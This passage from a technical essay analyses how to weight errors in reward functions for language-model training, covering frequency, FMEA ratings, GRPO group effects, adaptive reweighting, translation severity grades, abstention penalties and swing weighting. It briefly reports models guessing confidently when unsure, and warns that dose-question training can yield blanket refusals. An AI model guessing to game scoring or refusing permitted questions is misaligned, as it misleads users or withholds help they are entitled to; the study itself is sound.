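Roberts distinguishes comparisons that have no meaning from comparisons for which information is missing, and argues that the missing information can sometimes be estimated. Whether some errors belong to the first group is a philosophical dispute, but we can probably get much of the missing information about ordinary errors by asking reviewers. To rank the text with one major error against the text with three minor ones, we only need to know whether a major error counts for more than three minor ones. If a reviewer says it does, the code of 2 is wrong, and any code above 3 will put those two texts in the right order.

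## Frequency: how often an error occurs and how much it shapes training

Frequency is the easiest of the three proposed bases to measure, because a team can count errors without first agreeing on how bad they are. But the count depends on which outputs the team looks at. Suppose a medical assistant gives a wrong dose in 20% of its answers about children's medicines. If one user question in 1,000 is about children's medicines, users see the error in one answer in 5,000. If such questions make up 5% of the training prompts, the error appears in one training output in 100, 50 times as often as users see it.

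The current error rate, 20%, shows how much the policy can improve on these questions. Exposure, one in 5,000, determines how much harm users suffer. The frequency in training, one in 100, determines how often the algorithm can correct the error. Wu and colleagues counted errors in their starting model's answers to one set of questions, so their counts are weak evidence of exposure in a product.

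### Counting frequency twice

If the reward subtracts a fixed amount for each error, frequent errors already lower it more in total. Suppose an average answer contains 3 irrelevant clauses and 0.5 false sentences, and suppose for the moment that the two faults are equally bad. With equal weights, the average answer loses 3 points for irrelevance and 0.5 for falsehood, a ratio of 6 to 1. If the developer instead sets the weights in proportion to frequency, the penalties become 3 × 3 = 9 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a ratio of 36 to 1. One irrelevant clause then counts as much as six false sentences, which the harm of the two faults doesn't justify.

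How much the score already reflects an error's frequency depends on how it treats repeated errors within an answer. The table gives the penalty at a weight of 1.

| Score | 1 false sentence in 5 | 1 false sentence in 20 | 2 false sentences in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false sentences | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of sentences that are false | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Whether any sentence is false | 1 | 1 | 1 |

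Penalizing the number of false sentences in an answer suits cases where readers may act on each one separately, but it makes an empty answer the safest unless another score rewards content. Penalizing the share of sentences that are false lets the model reduce the penalty by adding true ones, as with the precision term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used. A yes/no check for any false sentence adds no further penalty after the first. All three methods still reflect how many answers contain false sentences, because training averages the reward over many outputs.

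Developers can legitimately use frequency to correct a mismatch between training and use. In the example of children's medicines, the developer could make those questions count for a fiftieth as much. Normalisation in standard GRPO would cancel a factor of 1/50 applied to their rewards, so the developer would have to sample the questions less often or scale the updates after normalisation.

### Expected harm and the risk priority number

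The expected harm from all error types is

$$H=\sum_k f_k h_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the average number of errors of type $k$ per answer in use and $h_k$ is the harm that one of them does. If the training prompts resemble real use and the reward subtracts $h_k$ for each error, the average penalty is exactly $H$. The weight therefore only has to represent severity, and the outputs supply the frequency. If common but trivial errors dominate the total, the severity figures are probably wrong, which is one reason why some translation graders give minor punctuation errors a very low weight.

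Multiplying frequency by severity is still useful for deciding which errors to work on first. The calculation requires real quantities, but engineers have long used ratings instead. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a 10 for detection means that checks are very unlikely to catch the failure. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. The general method dates from 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022).

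The ratings are ordinal, so their product has no definite meaning. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) studied two hospital teams that used the method on the handling of two antibiotics. On the teams' scale, an occurrence rating of 8 meant once a month and a rating of 9 meant once every three or four days. Moving from 8 to 9 multiplies the real frequency by more than eight but the risk priority number by only 1.125. With equal detection ratings, a monthly failure of severity 7 (7 × 8 = 56) therefore ranks above a twice-weekly failure of severity 6 (6 × 9 = 54), although nobody has judged whether one point of severity should outweigh that difference in frequency.

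Shebl and colleagues also repeat objections that *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) raised. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, so very different failures often tie. The effect of one rating also depends on the others. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do ratings of 8, 3 and 8, but adding one point to severity, the first rating, raises the product to 256 in the first case and 216 in the second.

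The car industry has since moved away from multiplying the three ratings. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2019) and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the risk priority number with a lookup table called Action Priority. The table emphasizes severity most, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou compares a life-threatening failure that checks usually catch, rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection, with a failure that customers hardly notice, rated 2, 6 and 10. Both have a risk priority number of 120, but the table gives the first high priority and the second low priority.

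Even people who used the old number didn't rely on it alone for severe failures. Quality Digest (2020) explains that the earlier automotive practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its ratings. Some hospital pharmacists still multiply the ratings, but those in *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis* also treated every failure with the top severity score as high-risk.

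Action Priority can't supply reward weights, because it ranks actions as high, medium or low and has no unit. Reward designers can still learn from the episode to count errors wherever possible instead of rating how common they seem. The hospital teams' occurrence ratings bore little relation to how often staff had reported the same failures. Neither team listed omitted doses, the most common kind of failure in the relevant incident reports (7 of 22). Twenty-two reports is a small sample, and staff surely don't report everything, but a team training a language model can avoid both problems by generating 10,000 outputs and counting the errors.

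### Why rare errors teach little

An accurate count doesn't make a rare error easy to train away. If an error occurs in 0.1% of outputs to a prompt and GRPO samples eight outputs, the probability that at least one contains the error is

$$1-(1-0.001)^8\approx 0.008.$$

In the other 99.2% of groups, all eight outputs have the same score for this error. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the score cancels out, whatever its weight. If the outputs also score the same on everything else, the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such prompts zero-variance prompts.

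An error that appears in 99.9% of outputs, like a very rare one, seldom gives the algorithm a contrast, because only 0.8% of groups contain an output without the error. At an error rate of 10% or 90%, about 57% of groups contain outputs with and without the error, and at 50% nearly all do.

In the few groups where the rare error appears, a larger weight can have only a small effect. When one output in eight has the error, normalisation stops its reward from falling more than about 2.65 standard deviations below the group's mean, however large the weight. The update is also noisy because it rests on a single bad output, and a larger weight magnifies the noise along with the signal. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) derives the noise for rare successes, and the arithmetic is the same for rare errors. If outputs of both kinds vary equally, comparing one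 bad output with seven good ones has a sampling variance 1 + 1/7 ≈ 1.14 times that of a single output, against 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 times for four of each.

Rare good behaviour has a similar problem. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group of sampled answers can include both right and wrong ones and still miss an unusual right one. Training then reinforces the right answers that were sampled, and the unusual one can become less likely even while overall accuracy rises. This problem is most likely at intermediate group sizes, because very small groups often lack a mix of right and wrong answers and very large ones usually include the unusual answer.

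### Choosing prompts that provoke the error

A developer can make a rare error common by changing the prompts. If the wrong dose appears in 0.1% of outputs on ordinary medical questions but in 20% on questions that give a child's weight in pounds, then the share of groups of eight outputs with at least one wrong dose rises from 0.8% on the ordinary questions to 83% on the others. The same amount of sampling therefore produces about a hundred times as many useful groups. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists related remedies for tasks where every attempt fails, such as shifting sampling to other tasks or revising failed attempts using a known right answer.

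Choosing more prompts where an error can occur has an advantage over raising the error's weight, because it keeps the relative penalties the same. A wrong dose is still penalized as much as the same number of irrelevant clauses, but that tradeoff comes up more often in training. Raising the weight as well would count the error's importance twice, since the added prompts already increase its share of training.

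The method depends on the trained behavior generalizing to ordinary prompts, which the developer should test. The policy can also overgeneralize. For example, if it is trained only on questions about children's doses that it is likely to get wrong, it may learn to refuse all questions about those doses, so the training set also needs similar questions that it should answer directly.

### Raising the weight of whatever the policy fails

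Three methods from 2026 adjust the weights during training based on the policy's current performance. All three give more weight to frequent failures. This deliberately counts frequency twice and is intended to help the policy learn faster.

The mildest version comes from Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, who trained models to answer medical questions. They assign each criterion to one of four classes, from nice-to-have to contraindication, with base weights of 4, 5, 6 and 8 in the settings they publish. Each training prompt has a twin with one relevant fact changed, such as the patient's age, and a label records how the criterion changes with that fact. Criteria with the same class and label form a group $g$ with a shared adjustment $\tau_g$:

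$$w_k=\omega_h e^{\tau_g},\qquad \tau_g\leftarrow\tau_g+0.1\,(L_g-\bar L).$$

Here $\omega_h$ is the base weight of the class, $L_g$ is the share of the group's criteria that the policy fails, and $\bar L$ is the mean of these shares. If the policy fails 60% of one group's criteria and the mean is 35%, that group's weights rise by about 2.5% at the end of the training stage. The adjustments must average zero, and none may raise a weight by more than 20%. A higher class must also keep a higher weight than a lower class with the same label.

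On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, MetaRubric scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points higher than GRPO with fixed rubrics, depending on the model. Much of this gain probably doesn't come from the weights, because MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria and gives credit only for content that is in the answer. Freezing the criteria's wording and weights lowered the score by 3.17 points on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, and by 4.40 on a test about dental X-rays. The wording mattered more than the weights on the health conversations, but less on the X-rays. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, so differences of this size are uncertain.

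Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, recompute the weights for every group of outputs:

$$w_k\propto w_k^{\text{base}}\,(1-P_k+\epsilon)^2.$$

$P_k$ is the average score on criterion $k$ as a share of the maximum, with the group's better outputs counting for more, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The method then rescales the weights to keep their total the same. Squaring makes the weights very sensitive to differences in score. If two criteria start with equal weights and the policy scores 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the second, the second gets about 25 times the weight of the first. Even if the designer had given the first criterion five times the weight of the second, it would end up with about a fifth as much.

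Across six benchmarks, Focal Reward beat the best fixed weighting by an average of 1.38 to 2.50 points, depending on the model. It mainly improved performance on criteria where the untrained model did badly. For the smallest model on general prompts, the share of outputs that passed these hard criteria rose from 39.2% with fixed weights to 47.4%, while the share that passed the easy ones fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. Its answers were also about 20% shorter.

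Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained a model to compare other models' answers by simulating a discussion between several judges. The reward combines four scores, for the correctness of the verdict, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and its format. Each score has a target $\rho_k$, and every five steps the software compares the target with the current average $\bar R_k$:

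$$\tilde w_k=w_k\,[1+\alpha(\rho_k-\bar R_k)],\qquad w_k\leftarrow 0.3\,w_k+0.7\,\tilde w_k.$$

The factor $\alpha$ is 0.5 for a score below its target and 0.1 for a score above it. Before the second step, the software limits $\tilde w_k$ to between 3 and 10 for correctness and between 1 and 4 for the other scores. Correctness starts with a weight of 5 and a target of 0.95. If it averages 0.75, its weight rises to 5.35 in one update. Weights fall much more slowly, so the rule works mainly by raising the weights of lagging scores. Format, for example, has a target of 0.99, so even a perfect score lowers its weight by only 0.07% per update.

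Replacing fixed weights with adaptive ones raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 85.0% to 87.5% on RM-Bench, two tests of how well models judge answers. Qian and colleagues tested only one fixed setting, so better fixed weights might have narrowed the gap.

All three rules are also subject to the limit on what weights can do within a group. They increase the weight most for a yes/no criterion that the policy fails in every output, but that criterion has no effect on the update until at least one output meets it.

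### When a steering weight changes the destination

The main objection to these methods is that a weight chosen to speed up learning doesn't reflect how much an error matters. This is harmless if some policy is best on every criterion, because that policy is then best under any set of positive weights, and changing the weights only affects how quickly training reaches it. If improving one score means lowering another, the weights also affect which policy training reaches.

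In a made-up example, a model is scored on accuracy $a$ and brevity $b$, and no policy can do better than $a^2+b^2=1$. The designer values accuracy four times as much as brevity. With fixed weights of 4 and 1, training ends at $a=0.97$ and $b=0.24$. Under the Focal Reward rule, the low brevity score keeps raising the weight on brevity until training settles at about $a=0.79$ and $b=0.62$. The designer's valuation, $4a+b$, is then 3.76 instead of 4.12. With limits of 20% on each weight, like those in MetaRubric, it would be 4.10. Tight limits prevent most of the drop in this example, but they also restrict how much adjusting the weights can influence training.

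Fan and Yoon say that reweighting should change emphasis without changing what the rubric values, and their limits mostly serve that purpose. But the rule that keeps the classes in order applies only to criteria with the same label, so a should-have criterion can rise from 5 to 6 while a must-have criterion with a different label falls from 6 to 5. In an example they call illustrative, the weight for using evidence falls from 6 to 5 and the penalty for overstating it rises from 6 to 8, which exceeds their published 20% limit on increases.

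JudgePanel's limits are much wider, allowing the ratio of correctness to format to move from 5:2 to anything between 3:4 and 10:1. The objection is still weak there, because good format and discussion are only means to a correct verdict, and Qian and colleagues could measure the verdicts directly.

Focal Reward is the most likely to override the starting weights, because it preserves their total but not their ratios. Huang and colleagues tested it with equal starting weights and with weights that a language model had assigned by importance. After reweighting, the two sets had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical proportions). They present this as robustness, which is useful to a designer who distrusts the starting weights, but it also means that training largely overrides weights a designer chose carefully. The comparison seems to use average weights for bands of criteria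 with similar room for improvement, so individual criteria may keep more of their original importance than a similarity of 0.9 would imply.

Huang and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns the best direction for the next update, not the final policy. It also assumes that the useful signal from a criterion grows with the room for improvement, with the same functional form as the weighting rule. Their results are more reassuring. On general prompts, the pass rate on easy criteria fell by 0.3 or 0.4 points for all three models, and on science prompts it rose by 0.5 to 0.8. The criteria in those experiments evidently didn't conflict much, though pass rates by difficulty could still hide a loss on a few important criteria. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that reweighting may amplify a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails good answers on some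 criterion, the rule raises that criterion's weight as if the model had neglected it.

Two further results suggest that these weights steer training temporarily and shouldn't be read as judgments of how much each error matters. When Huang and colleagues computed the focal weights once and froze them, the average score on four benchmarks was 46.0, compared with 48.6 for changing weights and 46.1 for equal weights. Fan and Yoon retrained a model from the start with MetaRubric's final rubric, including its weights. The model scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below the 13.0 of the full method and the 10.6 of ordinary GRPO with the original rubric.

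A developer who uses adaptive weights can therefore keep a second, fixed set that represents how much each error matters, and use it to choose between saved versions of the policy. The developer could also switch to the fixed weights for the last part of training, so that the final policy reflects the intended trade-offs. None of the three comparisons includes this switch, so it is unclear how much of the reported gains would remain after it.

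## Severity: grading errors by the harm they do

Counting errors doesn't show how much each one matters, so weights meant to reflect importance must be based on a judgment of harm. Translation has the most developed system for judging harm. Reviewers mark each error in a text and grade its severity, and researchers have converted these grades into numbers and used them as training rewards.

### The translation scheme

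Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) came out of two EU projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. A reviewer highlights each error, assigns it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grades its severity. At Google, Freitag, Foster and colleagues adapted the scheme for *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) and had professional translators apply it to ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English. A major error may mislead or confuse the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. Readers would notice a minor error but still get the full meaning. A third grade, neutral, is for personal preferences and doesn't affect the score.

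| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (text too garbled to pick out separate errors) | 25 |
| Other major errors | 5 |
| Minor errors, except punctuation | 1 |
| Minor punctuation errors | 0.1 |

The score for a segment, usually a sentence, is the sum of its errors' weights, so lower scores are better. Reviewers mark at most five errors per segment, which makes 25 the worst possible score.

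Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. For each weight, they resampled the data to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. That is a good reason to use 5 in an evaluation, but it isn't evidence that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

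The exact weight given to major errors hardly matters for ranking systems. Freitag and colleagues list the points that each system lost to major and minor errors, so we can recompute the totals with other weights. Any major weight between about 1.4 and 10 puts the ten English–German systems in the same order, because systems with more major errors mostly have more minor ones too. A training reward is more sensitive to the weight, since the policy can trade one kind of error for the other. At a weight of 5, the policy gains by removing a major error even if it introduces four minor ones, and a weight of 10 raises that number to nine.

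The punctuation weight does reflect a view about harm. Errors in spacing or quotation mark style don't change the meaning, and software can easily correct them, so Freitag and colleagues wanted them to do little more than separate otherwise equal systems. Punctuation accounted for a fifth of the errors marked in the German translations but less than 2% of the machine systems' average score. If minor punctuation errors had a weight of 1, punctuation would have accounted for about 13% of the score.

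Many versions of MQM also have a critical grade for errors that are especially harmful in a particular application. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its definition depends on the application, and they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. This seems reasonable for comparing systems on news articles, but it means that omitting the "not" from "do not take with alcohol" in a translated medicine leaflet gets the same 5 points as naming the wrong winner of a football match in a news report.

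Schemes that keep the critical grade weight it differently. The suggested weights in the MQM standard are 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors, while another common set is 1, 5 and 10. One critical error therefore counts as much as ten major errors in the first scheme and two in the second.

### Severity grades as training rewards

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) uses severity grades to train translation models. An automatic evaluator, xCOMET, marks the faulty stretches of a translation and grades each one as minor, major or critical. A severity map then gives every word a number based on its grade, and a version of PPO trains the model on these numbers.

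They compared five maps on English-to-French translation, starting from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on example translations. The last column of the table gives scores on COMET-22, an automatic measure of translation quality. Fine-tuning alone scored 86.01.

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
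| Standard MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Custom | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Reversed custom | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

The standard weights did not clearly improve on fine-tuning. The custom map did best on five of the six quality measures. The sixth, which compares short strings of characters with a reference translation, fell from 67.6 to about 60 under every map.

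Ramos and colleagues attribute the custom map's success to its gradual steps, because abrupt changes in reward can destabilise training. In this map, a word in a minor error scores 4 points less than a correct word, one in a major error 6 points less and one in a critical error 7 points less. A critical error is therefore penalised only 1.75 times as heavily as a minor one, compared with 25 times in the standard map.

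The maps differ in several ways, so these results don't show that severe errors deserve little extra weight. The custom map gives every word a positive number, even a critically wrong one, so longer translations tend to get more reward. The reversed custom map penalizes every word, including correct ones. Like the custom map, the reversed MQM map gives nearly every word a positive number, and its numbers barely vary with severity, but it gave by far the worst results. Its larger numbers may have contributed. With one model and one language pair, the comparison can't separate these explanations.

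Giving the number to each word also makes longer errors count more. Under the standard map, a five-word minor error has the same total weight as a one-word major error. Freitag and colleagues had deliberately ignored error length because it added little information beyond severity and category.

Human evaluation gave the method mixed support. Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German translations from 0 to 100. One translator's scores averaged 66.9 for the model trained with the custom map and 66.8 for a model trained on a single xCOMET score per sentence. The other's averaged 56.1 and 57.6. On a newer test with a larger model, the custom map averaged 82.6, which was 2.3 points better than the single score, and its advantage was greatest on long texts. The map also marks where the errors are, so severity may not explain much of this advantage.

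The rubric methods RUBAS and MetaRubric assign severity to whole criteria rather than individual words. Under MetaRubric's base weights, a dangerous recommendation counts only twice as much as leaving out an optional extra. As with the translation weights, the ranking of errors is plausible, but it doesn't show how much more one error should count than another.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

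A model that is unsure of a fact can also say that it doesn't know. Whether this pays depends on how the reward treats a wrong answer compared with no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p-(1-p)L,$$

which is greater than 0 when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays |
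|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The penalty here is the number of right answers that would make up for one wrong one. A penalty of 1 may be about right for a film's release date, but 99 could be reasonable for a drug dose, in which case the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

Most tests of language models set the penalty for a wrong answer at 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Any guess with some chance of being right then scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimize their models for such tests produce models that guess when unsure. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday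 and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their remedy is to state the threshold in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, and the scoring would deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. This is the formula above, solved for the penalty. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

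A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if abstaining avoids it. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores −1, "I don't know" scores the same as a falsehood, and the threshold for answering is still zero. If abstaining scores $a$ instead of 0, the threshold becomes $(L+a)/(1+L)$. A developer who penalizes an unhelpful refusal by 0.2 and a wrong answer by 3 therefore sets the threshold at 70%, rather than the 75% it would be if abstaining scored 0.

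The same reasoning applies to an optional sentence in a long answer. At Wu and colleagues' default weights, a new sentence with two relevant sub-sentences received a small positive reward even if it was false, so including it raised the expected reward at any level of confidence. With the relevance weight at 0.2, the reward was 0.9 if the sentence was true and −0.1 if it was false, so including it raised the expected reward only if it had more than a 10% chance of being true. Few people would choose either threshold for a factual answer if asked directly.

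### What the price does to a ranking of models

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and an index from −100 to 100. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0, so each wrong answer cancels one right answer. This corresponds to $L=1$ and a threshold of 50%.

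Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 when the test came out. By autumn 2026 the best models scored much higher, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered.

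Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Combined with its score of 54, this implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, with 37% neither. From these shares we can work out how the two models would score at other penalties if they answered the same way.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
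|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 is the better model if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if it is more. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that no imperfect model is best in general when the threshold is unstated. A model might also guess less if its instructions stated the penalty, so the figure of 2 is probably too low for Fable 5.1 in that case.

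How much a model guesses can change quickly between versions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51% while being slightly more accurate, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Under this test's scoring, guesses that are right more than half the time raise the score, so a high hallucination rate isn't always a fault.

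The firm's overall index of model ability uses the same test with a different penalty for wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, for 5%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model fails to get right, so a wrong answer raises it more when there are few such questions. A model that is right on 20% of questions and wrong on 40% gains from answering another question when it is more than 48% sure. The threshold rises to 77% for a model that is right on 60% and wrong on 20%. If this formula were used as a reward, the penalty for mistakes would increase as the model learned more.

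Another approach doesn't require training with a single estimate of how harmful a wrong answer is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state its confidence along with its answer, and they subtract a Brier score from the reward for correctness. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is wrong after claiming 90% confidence loses 0.81, and one that claimed 50% loses 0.25. The expected loss is smallest when the stated confidence equals the real probability of being right. Damani and colleagues report that the method improves both accuracy and the reliability of the stated confidence. The same model could then be used in a medical application that withholds answers below 99% confidence and in a quiz game that shows them all.

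### Points for medical answers

For OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation and gave every criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults. The physician can see who is asking and why, so the same omission can count more heavily in one conversation than in another. General grades such as "major" reflect these differences only if the reviewer takes the situation into account.

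The range of points limits what the physicians can express. With whole points, the worst fault counts at most ten times as much as the slightest. If advice that could kill a patient gets a 10-point penalty, a slight lack of clarity must get at least 1 point. Eleven slight lapses in clarity then outweigh the potentially fatal advice, though hardly anyone would accept that advice to avoid them. The MQM standard's range of 1 to 100 is wider, but even a ratio of 100 to 1 is low for that comparison.

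The effect of a fault on the score also depends on the rest of the rubric. The standard rubric formula divides by the sum of the positive points, so a fault of −10 lowers the score by 0.5 if the rubric has 20 positive points and by 0.125 if it has 80. Each fault therefore lowers the score less when the physician lists more good things that an answer could do. GRPO's normalisation mostly cancels this difference, but it remains in an average over conversations.

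### How far graders agree

Severity weights also depend on whether different people would grade the same error alike. In Freitag and colleagues' study, six translators for each language pair each graded similar amounts of every system's output, so their average scores should have been close. The harshest translator's average was 1.45 times the mildest's for German and 1.8 times for Chinese. These ratios are only a rough guide to disagreement about severity, because the averages also reflect how many errors each translator noticed, and the translators worked on partly different documents.

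The translators graded 27% of mistranslations as major in the German translations, but 72% in the English translations from Chinese. Freitag and colleagues consider Chinese to English the harder task, which may fully explain the difference. But different translators graded each language pair, and they may also have had different ideas of what counts as major.

A grader who is harsh about everything does little damage in training, as long as the same grader scores all the outputs being compared. The two translators in Ramos and colleagues' evaluation gave the human reference translations averages of 76.0 and 60.0, but they ranked the references and the four models in almost the same order. Harshness about only one type of error does more damage, because it changes how much that type counts relative to the others. One of the translators working from Chinese gave accuracy errors about the average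 number of points but fluency errors almost twice the average. A policy trained on that translator's grades would give up about twice as much accuracy for the same gain in fluency as one trained on typical grades.

### Context and differences within a grade

Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. This is a strong objection to using one table of weights for all purposes, but a weaker one when the weights are for a single product, because the developer knows roughly who the users are and what they do with the answers. Their proposal of stating the penalty in the prompt partly solves the problem, since a developer can vary the penalty during training and whoever deploys the model can set it to suit the application. The model would then need to learn how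 to respond to a penalty, which is easier than learning how much harm every error does to every possible user.

Differences within a grade are harder to deal with. Suppose a model makes 100 major errors, of which 95 do 3 units of harm each and 5 do 43 units each. The average harm is 5, so a weight of 5 per error gives a total penalty of 500, which matches the total harm. Now suppose training removes 90 of the milder errors because they are easier to fix. The penalty falls by 90%, from 500 to 50, but the harm falls by only 54%, from 500 to 230. The weight matched the average harm of the original errors, but training changed the mix. Fixing the five worst errors would have removed almost as much harm as fixing 72 of the milder ones, but it would have reduced the penalty by only 25 instead of 360.

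The obvious solution is to bring back the critical grade, but its large weight also magnifies grading mistakes. With weights of 10 for major errors and 100 for critical ones, a grader who wrongly marks 10% of major errors as critical raises the average penalty for major errors from 10 to 19. If the grader also marks half of the critical errors as major, the average penalty for critical errors falls from 100 to 55, and the effective ratio is about 3 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

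Freitag and colleagues' choice makes sense for an evaluation that only ranks systems, where avoiding this noise is worth the loss of detail. A developer training a medical or legal assistant has more reason to keep severity grades and to define them by features a grader can check. "A dose more than twice the recommended maximum" leaves less room for disagreement than "a critical error", and the developer can decide once, with expert advice, how severe such an error is, instead of leaving that to each grader.

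## Asking stakeholders for weights: swing weighting and disagreement

Experts can grade the severity of errors, but the people who use the answers or bear the consequences may weigh them differently. The obvious way to find out is to ask them how important each criterion is. For PRISM, a public dataset, 1,396 people living in 35 countries rated the importance of several qualities of AI answers on a scale from 0 to 100 before talking with different models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports mean ratings of 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality, 80.5 for safety and 69.8 for creativity.

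Turning these ratings into weights would make factuality count about 1.3 times as much as creativity, but the survey didn't specify which improvements to compare. A weight multiplies a difference in scores, so the ratio has to compare a particular improvement in factuality with a particular improvement in creativity. Going from ten false sentences to none surely matters more than making a dull answer inspiring, but correcting a date that is off by a day, which also improves factuality, may matter less. For this reason, Parnell and Trainor (2009) say in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* that asking how much someone prefers one measure to another is an inadequately defined question.

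In a standard example, an engineer is choosing between bridge designs that all far exceed the safety standard. The engineer can reasonably give safety a low weight because the differences in safety between these designs matter little, even though safety itself matters enormously.

### Swing weighting step by step

In swing weighting, the interviewer states the range of each criterion, from its worst level to its best, and the stakeholder judges the improvement across that range, called a swing. In an invented example, a model's answers contain 0 to 2 false sentences, 0 to 3 missing facts and 0 to 6 irrelevant sub-sentences.

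1. The stakeholder imagines an answer with the worst level of everything, so two false sentences, three missing facts and six irrelevant sub-sentences.
2. The interviewer asks which type of error they would remove completely if they could remove only one. They choose the false sentences, and this swing gets a rating of 100.
3. The stakeholder rates the other swings against it. Supplying all three missing facts gets 60, and removing all six irrelevant sub-sentences gets 30.
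4. The developer divides each rating by their sum, 190, to get normalised weights.
5. The developer divides each normalised weight by the number of errors in its range, to get a weight per error.

| Error type | Range | Swing rating | Normalised weight | Weight per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sentences | 0–2 | 100 | 0.526 | 0.263 |
| Missing facts | 0–3 | 60 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Irrelevant sub-sentences | 0–6 | 30 | 0.158 | 0.026 |

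With $F$, $M$ and $I$ for the three counts, the reward is

$$R=-0.263F-0.105M-0.026I.$$

One false sentence therefore counts as much as 2.5 missing facts or ten irrelevant sub-sentences. Under Wu and colleagues' default weights, it counts as much as about 1.7 irrelevant sub-sentences. The last step is easy to forget, but if the developer skipped it and multiplied the raw counts by the normalised weights, a false sentence would count as much as only 3.3 irrelevant sub-sentences.

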